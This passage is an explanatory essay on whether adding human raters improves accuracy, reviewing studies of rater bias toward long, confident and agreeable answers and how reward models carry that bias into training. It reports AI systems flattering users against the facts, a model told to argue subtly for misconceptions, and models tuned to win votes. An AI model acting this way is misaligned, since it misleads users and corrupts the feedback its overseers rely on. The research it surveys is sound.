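Average competence is a poor guide to a large panel's accuracy unless one knows how competence varies across items. Liu gives five mixtures of items in which a single vote is right 75 percent of the time. In one, a quarter of the items are always wrong and the rest always right, so adding votes changes nothing. In another, a third of the items have a competence of 0.25 and the rest are always right, and accuracy falls to 67 percent as votes are added. In a third, 51 percent of the items have a competence of 0.51 and the rest are always right, and accuracy climbs very slowly to 100 percent. In one of the remaining two, accuracy dips and later passes its starting point, while in the other it rises until there are five votes and then declines to 70 percent.

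For a given average competence *a* above one half, a huge panel does worst when misleading items are as common as possible. This happens when competence is just below one half on the misleading items and 1 on all others. The share of items the panel gets right is then barely above 2*a* − 1. With an average of 63 percent, that share can be as low as 26 percent, and the average must be at least 75 percent to guarantee that a huge panel is right on most items.

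*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) treats competence that varies according to a beta distribution, a family of smooth curves between 0 and 1. If the mean is above one half, majorities are right more often than single voters but can still be wrong however large they grow. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that such a distribution always has a tendency to competence. With parameters 3 and 2, for example, the curve has a single hump to the right of the middle, one rater is right 60 percent of the time, and a huge panel is right about 69 percent of the time. An average above one half is enough here because the curve's shape rules out a large cluster of items just below one half. Whether real items cluster there is an empirical question, but a shared taste can produce such a cluster when *t* is small for many items.

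Adding votes can lower an AI judge's score. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models decide whether coding agents' work met particular requirements. They ran one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, nine times on each decision, and a majority of the runs was right on 80.2 percent of them. On the other 19.8 percent, a single run was right 10.5 percent of the time, a majority of three 6.5 percent, and a majority of nine never. The last figure is zero by definition, because this group consists of the decisions that most of the nine runs got wrong. The judge's overall score on coding work is better evidence. It rose by 0.6 points with three votes and then fell, ending 3.6 points below its starting value with nine. The five other models in the same test all scored higher with nine votes than with one. The result shows that this rise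 and fall can occur, but because runs of a single model share all its habits, it doesn't show how competence is spread among human raters.

A pilot study cannot show how far to extend a panel, even with an answer key and unlimited items. Liu proves that five ratings per item determine the accuracy of panels of one, three and five raters, but not the accuracy of a panel of seven unless further assumptions are made. Rating more items makes the estimates for small panels more precise but gives no information about larger ones. In the second mixture, a pilot with three raters per item would show accuracy rising from 63 percent with one rater to 64.4 percent with three, even though accuracy starts to fall when more raters are added.

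## Do raters prefer longer and more confident answers even when they are wrong?

Raters may like long or confident responses, may overlook errors in them, and may choose a long, wrong response over a short, correct one. These are separate claims, and only the third can put competence below one half. In the planet example, most raters could enjoy the explanation about Mercury and miss its error, and Jupiter could still win because enough raters know the answer.

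Researchers have plenty of evidence that people like certain styles, some good evidence that style makes them overlook errors, and very little evidence of how often they choose a wrong answer over a right one. Most of the measurements are from 2023 and 2024, on models that developers have long since replaced.

### Liking length and formatting

People's preference for longer answers can be weak. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 19,600 human comparisons of paragraph-length answers. OpenAI researchers had collected these comparisons for WebGPT, a question-answering system from 2021. People chose the longer answer in 55.7 percent of them. In pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, the longer one had more upvotes 59.6 percent of the time.

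If length had nothing to do with quality, 55.7 percent would correspond to a bias toward longer answers of about 0.23 on the log-odds scale used earlier, close to the coefficient of 0.25 from Chatbot Arena. But a longer answer often contains more of what the reader needs, so some of these people were probably choosing the better answer. Counting how often the longer answer wins can't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality.

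A reward model trained on the WebGPT comparisons learned little besides the preference for longer answers. It predicted people's choices correctly 61.5 percent of the time. When Singhal and colleagues discarded some comparisons so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones, a new reward model was right only 52.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. People preferred longer answers only slightly, but the original model's scores followed length closely, with a correlation of 0.72 among responses to the same prompt.

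Training a language model on the WebGPT reward model's scores more than doubled the average length of its responses, from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). Length accounted for 98 percent of the increase in its score, compared with about half for the forum data. Singhal and colleagues also tried a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the model trained on the WebGPT reward model. These experiments were done in 2023 with a small model, and the simulated judges may themselves favor longer responses.

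Votes on public sites show an effect of style on a larger scale. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 analysis behind the coefficient of 0.25, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang investigated why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The ranking changed once they adjusted for length and for Markdown, the markup that produces headers, lists and bold text. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment because newer models on the site had become more expressive. The data company Scale AI runs a rival site with votes on more recent models. When its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) appeared, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 led the ranking, and the company was adjusting for length, Markdown and loading time. All these analyses are observational, as Arena says of its own, and without an answer key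 they can't fully separate style from knowledge.

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where it took second place. Its answers were long and chatty, with many emoji. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked far lower when the site tested it. The episode suggests that a developer can tune a model to win votes, though the two versions may have differed in more than style. Nobody had marked the answers as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether voters chose errors over correct answers.

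Raters can be swayed by an answer's presentation for reasons other than its length or confidence. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked just over a hundred disabled people to compare two sets of comments on a short story about a disabled character. Each set picked out phrases that demean disabled people, explained the problem and suggested a correction. GPT-4o wrote one set. The researchers compiled the other from disabled people's comments, using GPT-4o to draft summaries and then editing them. Participants believed that both sets came from an AI system.

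Participants judging individual sentences agreed with each set of annotations about 72 percent of the time. But when asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9 percent chose the AI, 23.4 percent chose the human, and the rest had no preference.

So people can rate two sources as equally good on each point and still clearly prefer one. Yet the comments participants preferred here, which came from the AI, were concise and cautious. The AI wrote that a phrase "may reinforce stereotypes" and set out its overall analysis in bullet points. The human comments were blunt, and some participants found them wordy. The preference was also partly about substance, since several participants complained that the human corrections didn't fix the problems the explanations identified. There was no answer key here either, so preferring the AI wasn't a mistake.

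### Overlooking errors in long or confident answers

Testing whether length and tone affect people's judgment of correctness requires varying them while keeping the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice and trivia questions. For each answer, the model wrote nine versions of its reply, combining three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each of 179 people saw 40 questions, each with one version of the reply, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

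Confident wording raised these estimates strongly, and longer explanations raised them too. Neither was a sign of accuracy, because the researchers distributed the styles evenly across the questions, regardless of whether the model had answered correctly.

The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones either. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies with no explanation, a difference they attributed to chance. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, people reached about 0.59 or 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities reached between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. Steyvers calls this difference between people and models the "discrimination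 gap" in a UC Irvine (2025) statement on the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

Most participants had no specialist knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's reply, and they gave the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

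As with length, trusting confident wording would help people if the wording tracked accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only the estimates where the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in that subset. Trusting confident wording hurts people's judgment when a model's answers all sound equally confident, or when the wrong ones sound most confident.

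Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied confident tone in longer texts, namely news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave five models hidden instructions to be either cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and persuasive, as if they knew it very well. They used other hidden instructions to elicit simple or complex language. The models produced 1,500 responses. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each response, a second scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated its assertiveness and complexity.

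The instructions might have changed how many errors the responses really contained, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error. The figures below for factual errors exclude cases where the model refused to answer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Instruction on tone | Crowd marked a factual error | Authors found a factual error | Share of faulty responses the crowd missed |
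|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | at least 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | at least 79% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | at least 91% |

The last column shows minimum values because it assumes that every error the crowd marked was real. If some were false alarms, the crowd missed more. The crowd's ranking was the reverse of the authors', with the fewest errors marked in the assertive responses, where the authors found the most. The same happened with inconsistency, where a response misrepresents the text it is supposed to summarise or use. The crowd found it in 8.5 percent of the cautious responses and 2.6 percent of the assertive ones, while the authors found it in 14.6 percent of the cautious responses and 19.3 percent of the assertive ones. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowd marked.

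Pooling probably made the raters look worse as a group than they were individually. In an earlier experiment in the same study, Hosking and colleagues combined four raters' marks on each response by majority, counting a tie as half, and they used a similar set-up here. Four independent raters who each notice an error 19 percent of the time would have a pooled detection rate of about 9 percent, the highest rate consistent with the figures for assertive responses. If that happened, majority voting made poor detection worse, as Condorcet's formula predicts for people who are wrong more often than right. This reversal occurs in a yes-or-no task on responses that contain an error, which is a different task from choosing between two responses.

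The earlier experiment also suggests why people overlook errors in texts they like. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Such responses are off topic but no more likely than others to state falsehoods. Crowd workers nevertheless marked them more often as factually wrong, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters seem to form an overall impression first and then find errors to match. If so, a good impression may well lead them to miss real errors.

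Responses rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run in either direction, since people may perceive a text as confident because they think it is good. Longer responses also scored higher, until they became repetitive. Factual errors had little influence on quality scores. In the earlier experiment, a factual error lowered the overall score far less than a refusal to answer did. The people who scored quality were not the ones who checked for errors, so they may have missed the errors or noticed them and not minded much.

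This study is the most direct evidence that a confident tone hides errors, but it has limits. The authors were also the experts, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They found few errors, and their percentages correspond to about 14 faulty responses out of 57 in the assertive group and 6 out of 48 in the cautious group, so the difference in true error rates could be due to chance. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which left less to get wrong and less for the crowd to check. All five models date from 2023 or before. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues extend the basic finding about confident wording to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but the 91 percent figure may not hold for current models, whose errors are different.

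People miss far fewer errors when they have time and tools to check. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared human answers on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, with answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions. Twelve people with programming experience, most of them students, then had 20 minutes each to assess pairs of answers to up to eight questions. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't look up the original forum page or ask ChatGPT.

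Even so, the twelve participants accepted 39 percent of the incorrect answers as correct, a share known as the *false positive rate*. Seven of them said that thorough, readable and apparently insightful explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, but with only twelve people they could easily have missed a real relation.

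Raters have few chances to catch a confident source in an error and learn to distrust it. After accepting a false claim, a rater moves on to the next item, usually without ever finding out that the claim was false. A programmer whose code fails does find out, but often only after voting.

### Choosing the wrong answer over the right one

Overlooking errors and liking a style can together produce wrong choices. Suppose an item pairs a correct response with a wrong one that raters find more attractive. A share *m* of raters miss the error, and of these, a share *q* choose the wrong response. If everyone who spots the error chooses the correct response, then competence is

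$$p = 1 - mq$$

This is below one half exactly when *mq* is greater than one half. If fewer than half of the raters miss the error, even a strong preference for style cannot make most raters wrong. If nearly all of them miss it, a very weak preference is enough.

Kabir and colleagues' participants missed 39 percent of errors. At that rate, competence can't fall below 61 percent under these assumptions. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters missed 91 percent of errors in assertive text. At that rate, competence falls below one half as soon as 55 percent of those who miss the error choose the wrong response. The WebGPT raters' preference for longer answers was about that weak, and combining it with the 91 percent miss rate gives a competence of 49 percent.

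This only illustrates the sizes involved, because the two numbers come from different people doing different tasks. Real raters could do better, because contradictory responses give them a reason to check. Four of the twelve participants in Kabir and colleagues' study said they had judged correctness partly by comparing the answers. Raters could also do worse, because they sometimes suspect errors in the correct response, which the formula doesn't account for. Some may even prefer a response they know is wrong.

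A second rough calculation uses the results of Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants gave a correct answer a higher estimate than a wrong one about 59 percent of the time. In the model from the previous section, that corresponds to a pull towards the truth of *t* = 0.36. The voting sites gave pulls towards length between 0.17 and 0.39. Together, these values put competence between 49 and 55 percent when the wrong response is longer, and between 63 and 68 percent when the correct one is.

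This calculation also has weaknesses. The 59 percent comes from comparing answers to different questions, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Users who vote on replies to their own prompts may know more or less about the subject than the study's participants did.

Both calculations suggest that competence could be close to one half on hard items where the wrong response has the more attractive style. Near one half, small differences in competence matter most to a large panel. A majority of 1,001 independent raters is right about 74 percent of the time if each has a competence of 0.51, and about 26 percent of the time if each has 0.49. The calculations are too rough to show which side of one half raters are on, so we need studies that count their actual choices.

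Participants in the study by Kabir and colleagues preferred the ChatGPT answer in 34.8 percent of 56 comparisons, and 77 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. This does not prove that people choose wrong answers over right ones, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Someone who picked ChatGPT answers at random would have picked a wrong one 62.5 percent of the time.

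The participants' competence depends on how often they chose the ChatGPT answer when it was wrong. Multiplying the two percentages shows that they chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27 percent of all comparisons. If five eighths of the comparisons included a wrong ChatGPT answer, participants chose it in about 43 percent of those and the human answer in about 57 percent. Treating the 57 percent as their competence assumes that the human answers, which the person asking had accepted on the forum, were correct.

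That puts average competence over these items above one half, but not by a reliable margin. The estimate comes from only five questions, and with about 35 comparisons its standard error is roughly 8 percentage points. Not all participants finished the eight questions. If wrong ChatGPT answers made up less than 54 percent of the comparisons, competence was below one half. An average of 57 percent is also compatible with one or two of the five questions being misleading.

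These programmers preferred the human answers in almost two thirds of the comparisons, even though ChatGPT's answers were longer on average. They also rated the human answers as more correct, more concise and more useful. Ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. Only four said they liked ChatGPT's polite and well-structured language, and two preferred the casual tone of the human answers. People who can run the code are perhaps the least likely to be swayed by style, while many paid raters work faster and on subjects they know less well.

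*Style Over Substance*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu and Aji, comes closest to directly testing whether raters choose wrong answers. Wu and Aji built a set of machine-written answers with deliberate flaws and studied how crowd workers, experts and language models compared them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

The ratings were Elo scores so, as with Bradley-Terry scores, judges should choose the higher-scoring of two answers more than half of the time. This result therefore comes close to showing that the judges' competence is below one half, at least for some kinds of pairs. It is reasonable to mark down a very short answer, because it may leave out something the reader needs, but harder to defend ranking a false answer above an ungrammatical one, since bad grammar doesn't make a statement false.

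Many crowd workers probably missed the factual errors, rather than noticing them and caring more about style. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji proposed scoring answers separately on several dimensions instead of giving one overall verdict. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors and merely given them too little weight, a separate score for accuracy should have reflected them.

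## Do raters prefer flattering or agreeable answers even when they are wrong?

Unlike length or a confident tone, agreement depends on what the user believes. If the belief is true, the agreeable response is also correct. The worry is *sycophancy*, which means endorsing or praising what the user believes or has made, against the facts or sound judgment. In the most direct test so far, raters who had to choose between false agreement and a true correction mostly chose the correction. People seeking advice about their own lives seem to favor agreement more, but most studies of such advice have no correct answers to check against.

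### How much agreement counts in ordinary ratings

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. Crowd workers had already picked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the beliefs the user had stated or implied. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed the odds that raters preferred a response when the other features were equal.

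The regression predicted 71.3 percent of the choices in a held-out sample, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors. It remained so when the researchers left out parts of the data or other features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some of these checks. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Moving an even choice to 56 percent adds 0.24 to the log-odds, almost the same as Chatbot Arena's coefficient for length. On its own, a bias of this size toward the wrong answer makes a rater wrong more often than right only on items where the rater would otherwise be right less than 56 percent of the time.

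This analysis doesn't show how often raters chose a false response over a true one. GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful without an answer key, and the regression averages over users who were right and users who were wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a language model to label each claim a user made as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The model also scored every response from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts about 92 percent of the time.

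They applied this grader to three sets of human comparisons. One was HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had sampled. Each margin below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable response preferred | Less agreeable response preferred | Margin, all claims | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
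|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the user's role | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The two responses were equally agreeable in the remaining 40 to 70 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52 percent in Community Alignment. Part of that preference is justified, because raters are right to prefer agreement with a true claim, and in all three datasets the preference for agreement was stronger for valid factual claims than it was overall.

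Chatbot Arena's margin of 23.4 is the most worrying. It means that when two responses to an invalid moral or interpersonal claim differed in agreeableness, voters chose the more agreeable one at least 62 percent of the time. If the more agreeable response were always the worse one, voters' average competence on these items would be at most 38 percent.

The more agreeable answer probably isn't always the worse one. A gentle correction scores as more agreeable than a blunt one, and a rater who prefers it has made no mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted only the responses that endorsed something they should have challenged. Preferred responses were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to do this in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about equally likely in Community Alignment. A language model decided which endorsements were invalid, and its judgments on moral questions are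 a weaker standard than a checkable fact such as the length of Jupiter's day. The breakdown they highlight has no row for false factual claims, which are the closest to items with a checkable answer.

### False agreement against a true correction

In a second study, Sharma and colleagues did use checkable claims. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that bulls hate the colour red or that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state. About 125 came from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast on health myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, which one of the researchers verified. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

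A language model wrote two replies to each prompt. One corrected the user and explained the error. For the other reply, the researchers told the model to argue for the misconception and to deceive people subtly. They generated 4,096 versions of this false reply and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections, so the false replies had an advantage they would rarely have in ordinary use.

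Five crowd workers compared the two replies for each misconception, making 1,330 comparisons in total. They were asked only which reply was better and were told not to check facts elsewhere. None of them was the user who had stated the misconception.

The crowd workers tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Their average competence across misconceptions was above one half, even though the falsehoods were written to fool them and they could not look anything up. The workers had no stake in the user's belief unless they shared it, so the experiment tests resistance to persuasive arguments more than resistance to flattery. The model that wrote the replies dates from 2023, and a current one might argue more convincingly.

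The measure of difficulty is rough. Sharma and colleagues sorted the misconceptions into eight levels by the probability that Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, assigned to each being true. That probability was below 5 percent for 84 percent of the misconceptions, so most of the levels differ only slightly. The hardest level also includes arguable claims, such as that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions may be true. A rater who correctly sided with the user on one of those would have been counted as wrong, which could explain part of the decline on harder items.

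Sharma and colleagues plotted the results at each difficulty level for both the average rater and the majority of five, so the experiment is a small, direct test of pooling. The paper's text gives the direction of the human results but no percentages. The researchers cite this experiment when they suggest aggregating more people's preferences as a remedy, which is good advice for any misconception that raters, on average, judge correctly more than half the time.

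Each level contains about 33 misconceptions, and some of them may be misleading even if the majority does better than the average rater at that level. Pooling could then raise the average for the whole level while making the verdicts on the misleading ones worse, as in the first mixture of items described earlier.

Five votes are also too few to identify the misleading items. If each rater has a 60 percent chance of judging an item correctly, a majority of five will still choose the false reply about 32 percent of the time, so many of the wrong majorities could be due to chance. It would take perhaps a hundred votes on each misconception to find out which ones most people get wrong.

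Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 95 percent of the misconceptions, it scored the false reply above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right". But the false reply was a full paragraph and the correction was a single sentence that gave no reasons, so a preference for length or explanation could produce the same result. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher. On the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the false reply higher 45 percent of the time.

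Neither percentage measures the competence of human raters. Anthropic trained this reward model on both human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, and a reward model can make mistakes that its raters would not. The false replies had also been selected for high scores from a reward model, which may have raised their scores from this one.

### Rating replies to one's own views

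Sharma and colleagues expected independent raters to give more reliable feedback than raters who held the misconceptions themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is mainly about how training can magnify a bias in ratings, but it also builds on that expectation. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and language models when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses.

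Shapira and colleagues start from two possible motives for preferring agreement. A rater may favour the response that feels more supportive of the user, without sharing the user's belief, or the response that matches the rater's own belief, which they call self-agreement. Self-agreement is the taste for agreement described earlier. It leads a rater to prefer a wrong answer only when the rater shares the mistake, as the person who wrote the prompt nearly always does.

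Whether replacing authors with independent raters helps depends on which of the two motives raters have. In the earlier example of a taste for agreement, raters who held a misconception chose the correction 38 percent of the time, and the others chose it 92 percent of the time. If the motive is self-agreement and one independent rater in five shares the author's misconception, independent raters choose the correction 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 38 percent for authors. If raters instead like responses that support the user, whoever the user is, both groups choose the correction 38 percent of the time, and replacing authors achieves nothing.

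So the conjecture depends on how much of the preference for agreement is self-agreement. Shapira and colleagues do not test this, because their experiments score responses with reward models and involve no human raters. A direct test would have authors and independent raters judge the same pairs of responses, with a known correct response in each pair.

The closest evidence comes from the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin for the more agreeable response was far larger among Chatbot Arena's real users than among the HH-RLHF crowd workers, who were standing in for the user. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This may be because people want support most when something of their own is at risk, whereas someone playing the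 user's part becomes more careful.

These differences fit the conjecture but don't test it, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses. Across all claims, crowd workers had a slightly stronger preference for agreement than real users did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude only that the measured preference depends on who makes the choice, which examples they see and what the protocol requires them to do.

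### Advice about one's own conduct

People who ask whether they behaved badly have an obvious reason to prefer being told they didn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 804 people each imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge their conduct. The researchers chose four posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had defended. Each participant read and rated an AI reply that either defended the writer or sided with the forum.

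Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9 percent higher, or roughly 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with an added experiment, in which they told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a human. Participants rated the flattering replies as better in all three experiments.

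The forum's verdict, which the community reached before the experiment, serves as a rough standard for the imagined dilemmas. Participants on average gave a higher rating to the reply that was wrong by that standard. However, each participant saw only one reply. Someone who saw both would have read the case against the author as well as the case for, and might have judged differently. The ratings are therefore better evidence about systems that collect a thumbs-up on single responses than about comparisons between two.

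In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The flattering version again got higher quality ratings, by about 9 percent, or 0.46 points. But nobody knew who had been right in these conflicts, and a participant who had behaved well would have had good reason to rate the condemning version lower. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not whether that preference was mistaken.

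Participants with a real conflict at stake did not show a larger preference than those who imagined one, as they should have if personal involvement were the main cause of the bias. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the two experiments used different material and even the imagined dilemmas asked participants to take the user's side. But it does suggest that asking paid raters to put themselves in the user's place, as HH-RLHF did, could be enough to introduce some of the user's bias.

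The flattering replies also made participants consider themselves more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined dilemmas and one point in their own conflicts. In the simple model, a rater's ability to detect the truth and taste for agreement are fixed before the rater reads anything. But an agreeable response may persuade raters that the user is right and then get a higher rating because they agree with it.

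In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 percent of them, compared with the third expected by chance. If the remaining choices had split evenly between the other two, people would have picked the sycophantic AI over either one about 70 percent of the time in a two-way choice. That is a preference of almost 0.9 on the log-odds scale, more than twice the largest preference for length reported earlier.

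Those who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So people may know that the AI they enjoy talking to is not the best adviser. The same raters could pick different winners when asked "Which would you rather continue talking to?" and "Which gave the more accurate advice?"

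### Flattery that people notice

People reward flattery only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it without special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer on factual questions, the objective version ended up right 81.9 percent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 percent, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent.

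Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on satisfaction, trust or respect.

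Naveed and Fain caution that participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The policy questions have no agreed answer, and the accuracy figures come from a separate test that the participants never saw. The instructions also changed both the tone of the conversation and the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Still, the results suggest that approval levels off, since the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views between 72 and 80 percent of the time and further agreement did not raise approval.

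Some kinds of flattery may put people off. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring how sycophantic an AI seems. One component, excitement, is associated with a positive view of the AI, but another, obsequiousness, is not. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' posts about ChatGPT. Some users had concluded that its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position, while others, including one who wrote as a mental health professional, defended its affirming manner. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so their complaints don't show how many users overall would. But a 2025 update to GPT-4o provoked a public backlash for being too flattering.

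Praise may be easier to notice than less explicit forms of sycophancy, such as accepting the user's description of a situation without question or avoiding direct disagreement. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), experts fairly consistently recognise unwarranted praise as sycophantic, though they disagree about many other behaviours. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

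Raters who mark down only the flattery they notice would discourage gushing praise but still reward a response that calmly accepts a false premise. Adding raters would not help unless some of them recognised the premise as false. Nobody has yet measured how often raters reward such responses when there is a known correct answer and the rater is the user, the combination most likely to take competence below one half.

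## What happens when models are trained on ratings that share a bias?

A reward model trained on ratings that share a bias reproduces the bias at roughly its true size. Training a language model with that reward model can then turn a slight preference among raters into something the language model does nearly every time. This training can also change the model's responses in ways that make raters worse at judging them.

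### How a reward model pools votes

A developer fits a Bradley-Terry model by finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. When many raters have compared the same two responses, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the raters' split. In the planet example, 56 percent of the pool chose Mercury, so the reward model scores the Mercury response higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

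This score difference reflects the size of the majority, which a majority verdict does not. Extra raters make the majority verdict on this item more certain to be wrong, but they don't push the score difference above 0.24; they only make the estimate of it more precise. With about 100 votes, the estimate is typically off by 0.20, and the correct response still comes out ahead in about one sample in nine. With 10,000 votes, the typical error is 0.02, and the correct response practically never comes out ahead. A small sample sometimes favors the correct response because its random errors happen to offset the bias, and this becomes rarer with more data from the same population.

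Combining the votes by majority before fitting the reward model makes the bias bigger. Suppose 101 raters vote on each of many items like this one, and the reward model is fitted only to the majority verdicts. Mercury-style responses win 89 percent of those verdicts, so the fitted difference is about 2.1, almost nine times the raters' actual lean.

Careless clicking does less harm than a shared bias. If a fifth of the pool clicked at random, the split would move from 56–44 to about 55–45 and the difference would shrink from 0.24 to 0.19, but Mercury would still lead. Random clicks also shrink the difference on items that raters mostly get right, so they narrow the gaps between a reward model's scores without changing which answer scores higher.

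Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this distinction to raters' working conditions in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). They suggest that people who label under sustained stress may come to prefer different responses. If stress shifted raters' preferences in a consistent direction, pooling their ratings would not remove the shift, even if they worked independently. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but has no data on whether stress has this effect.

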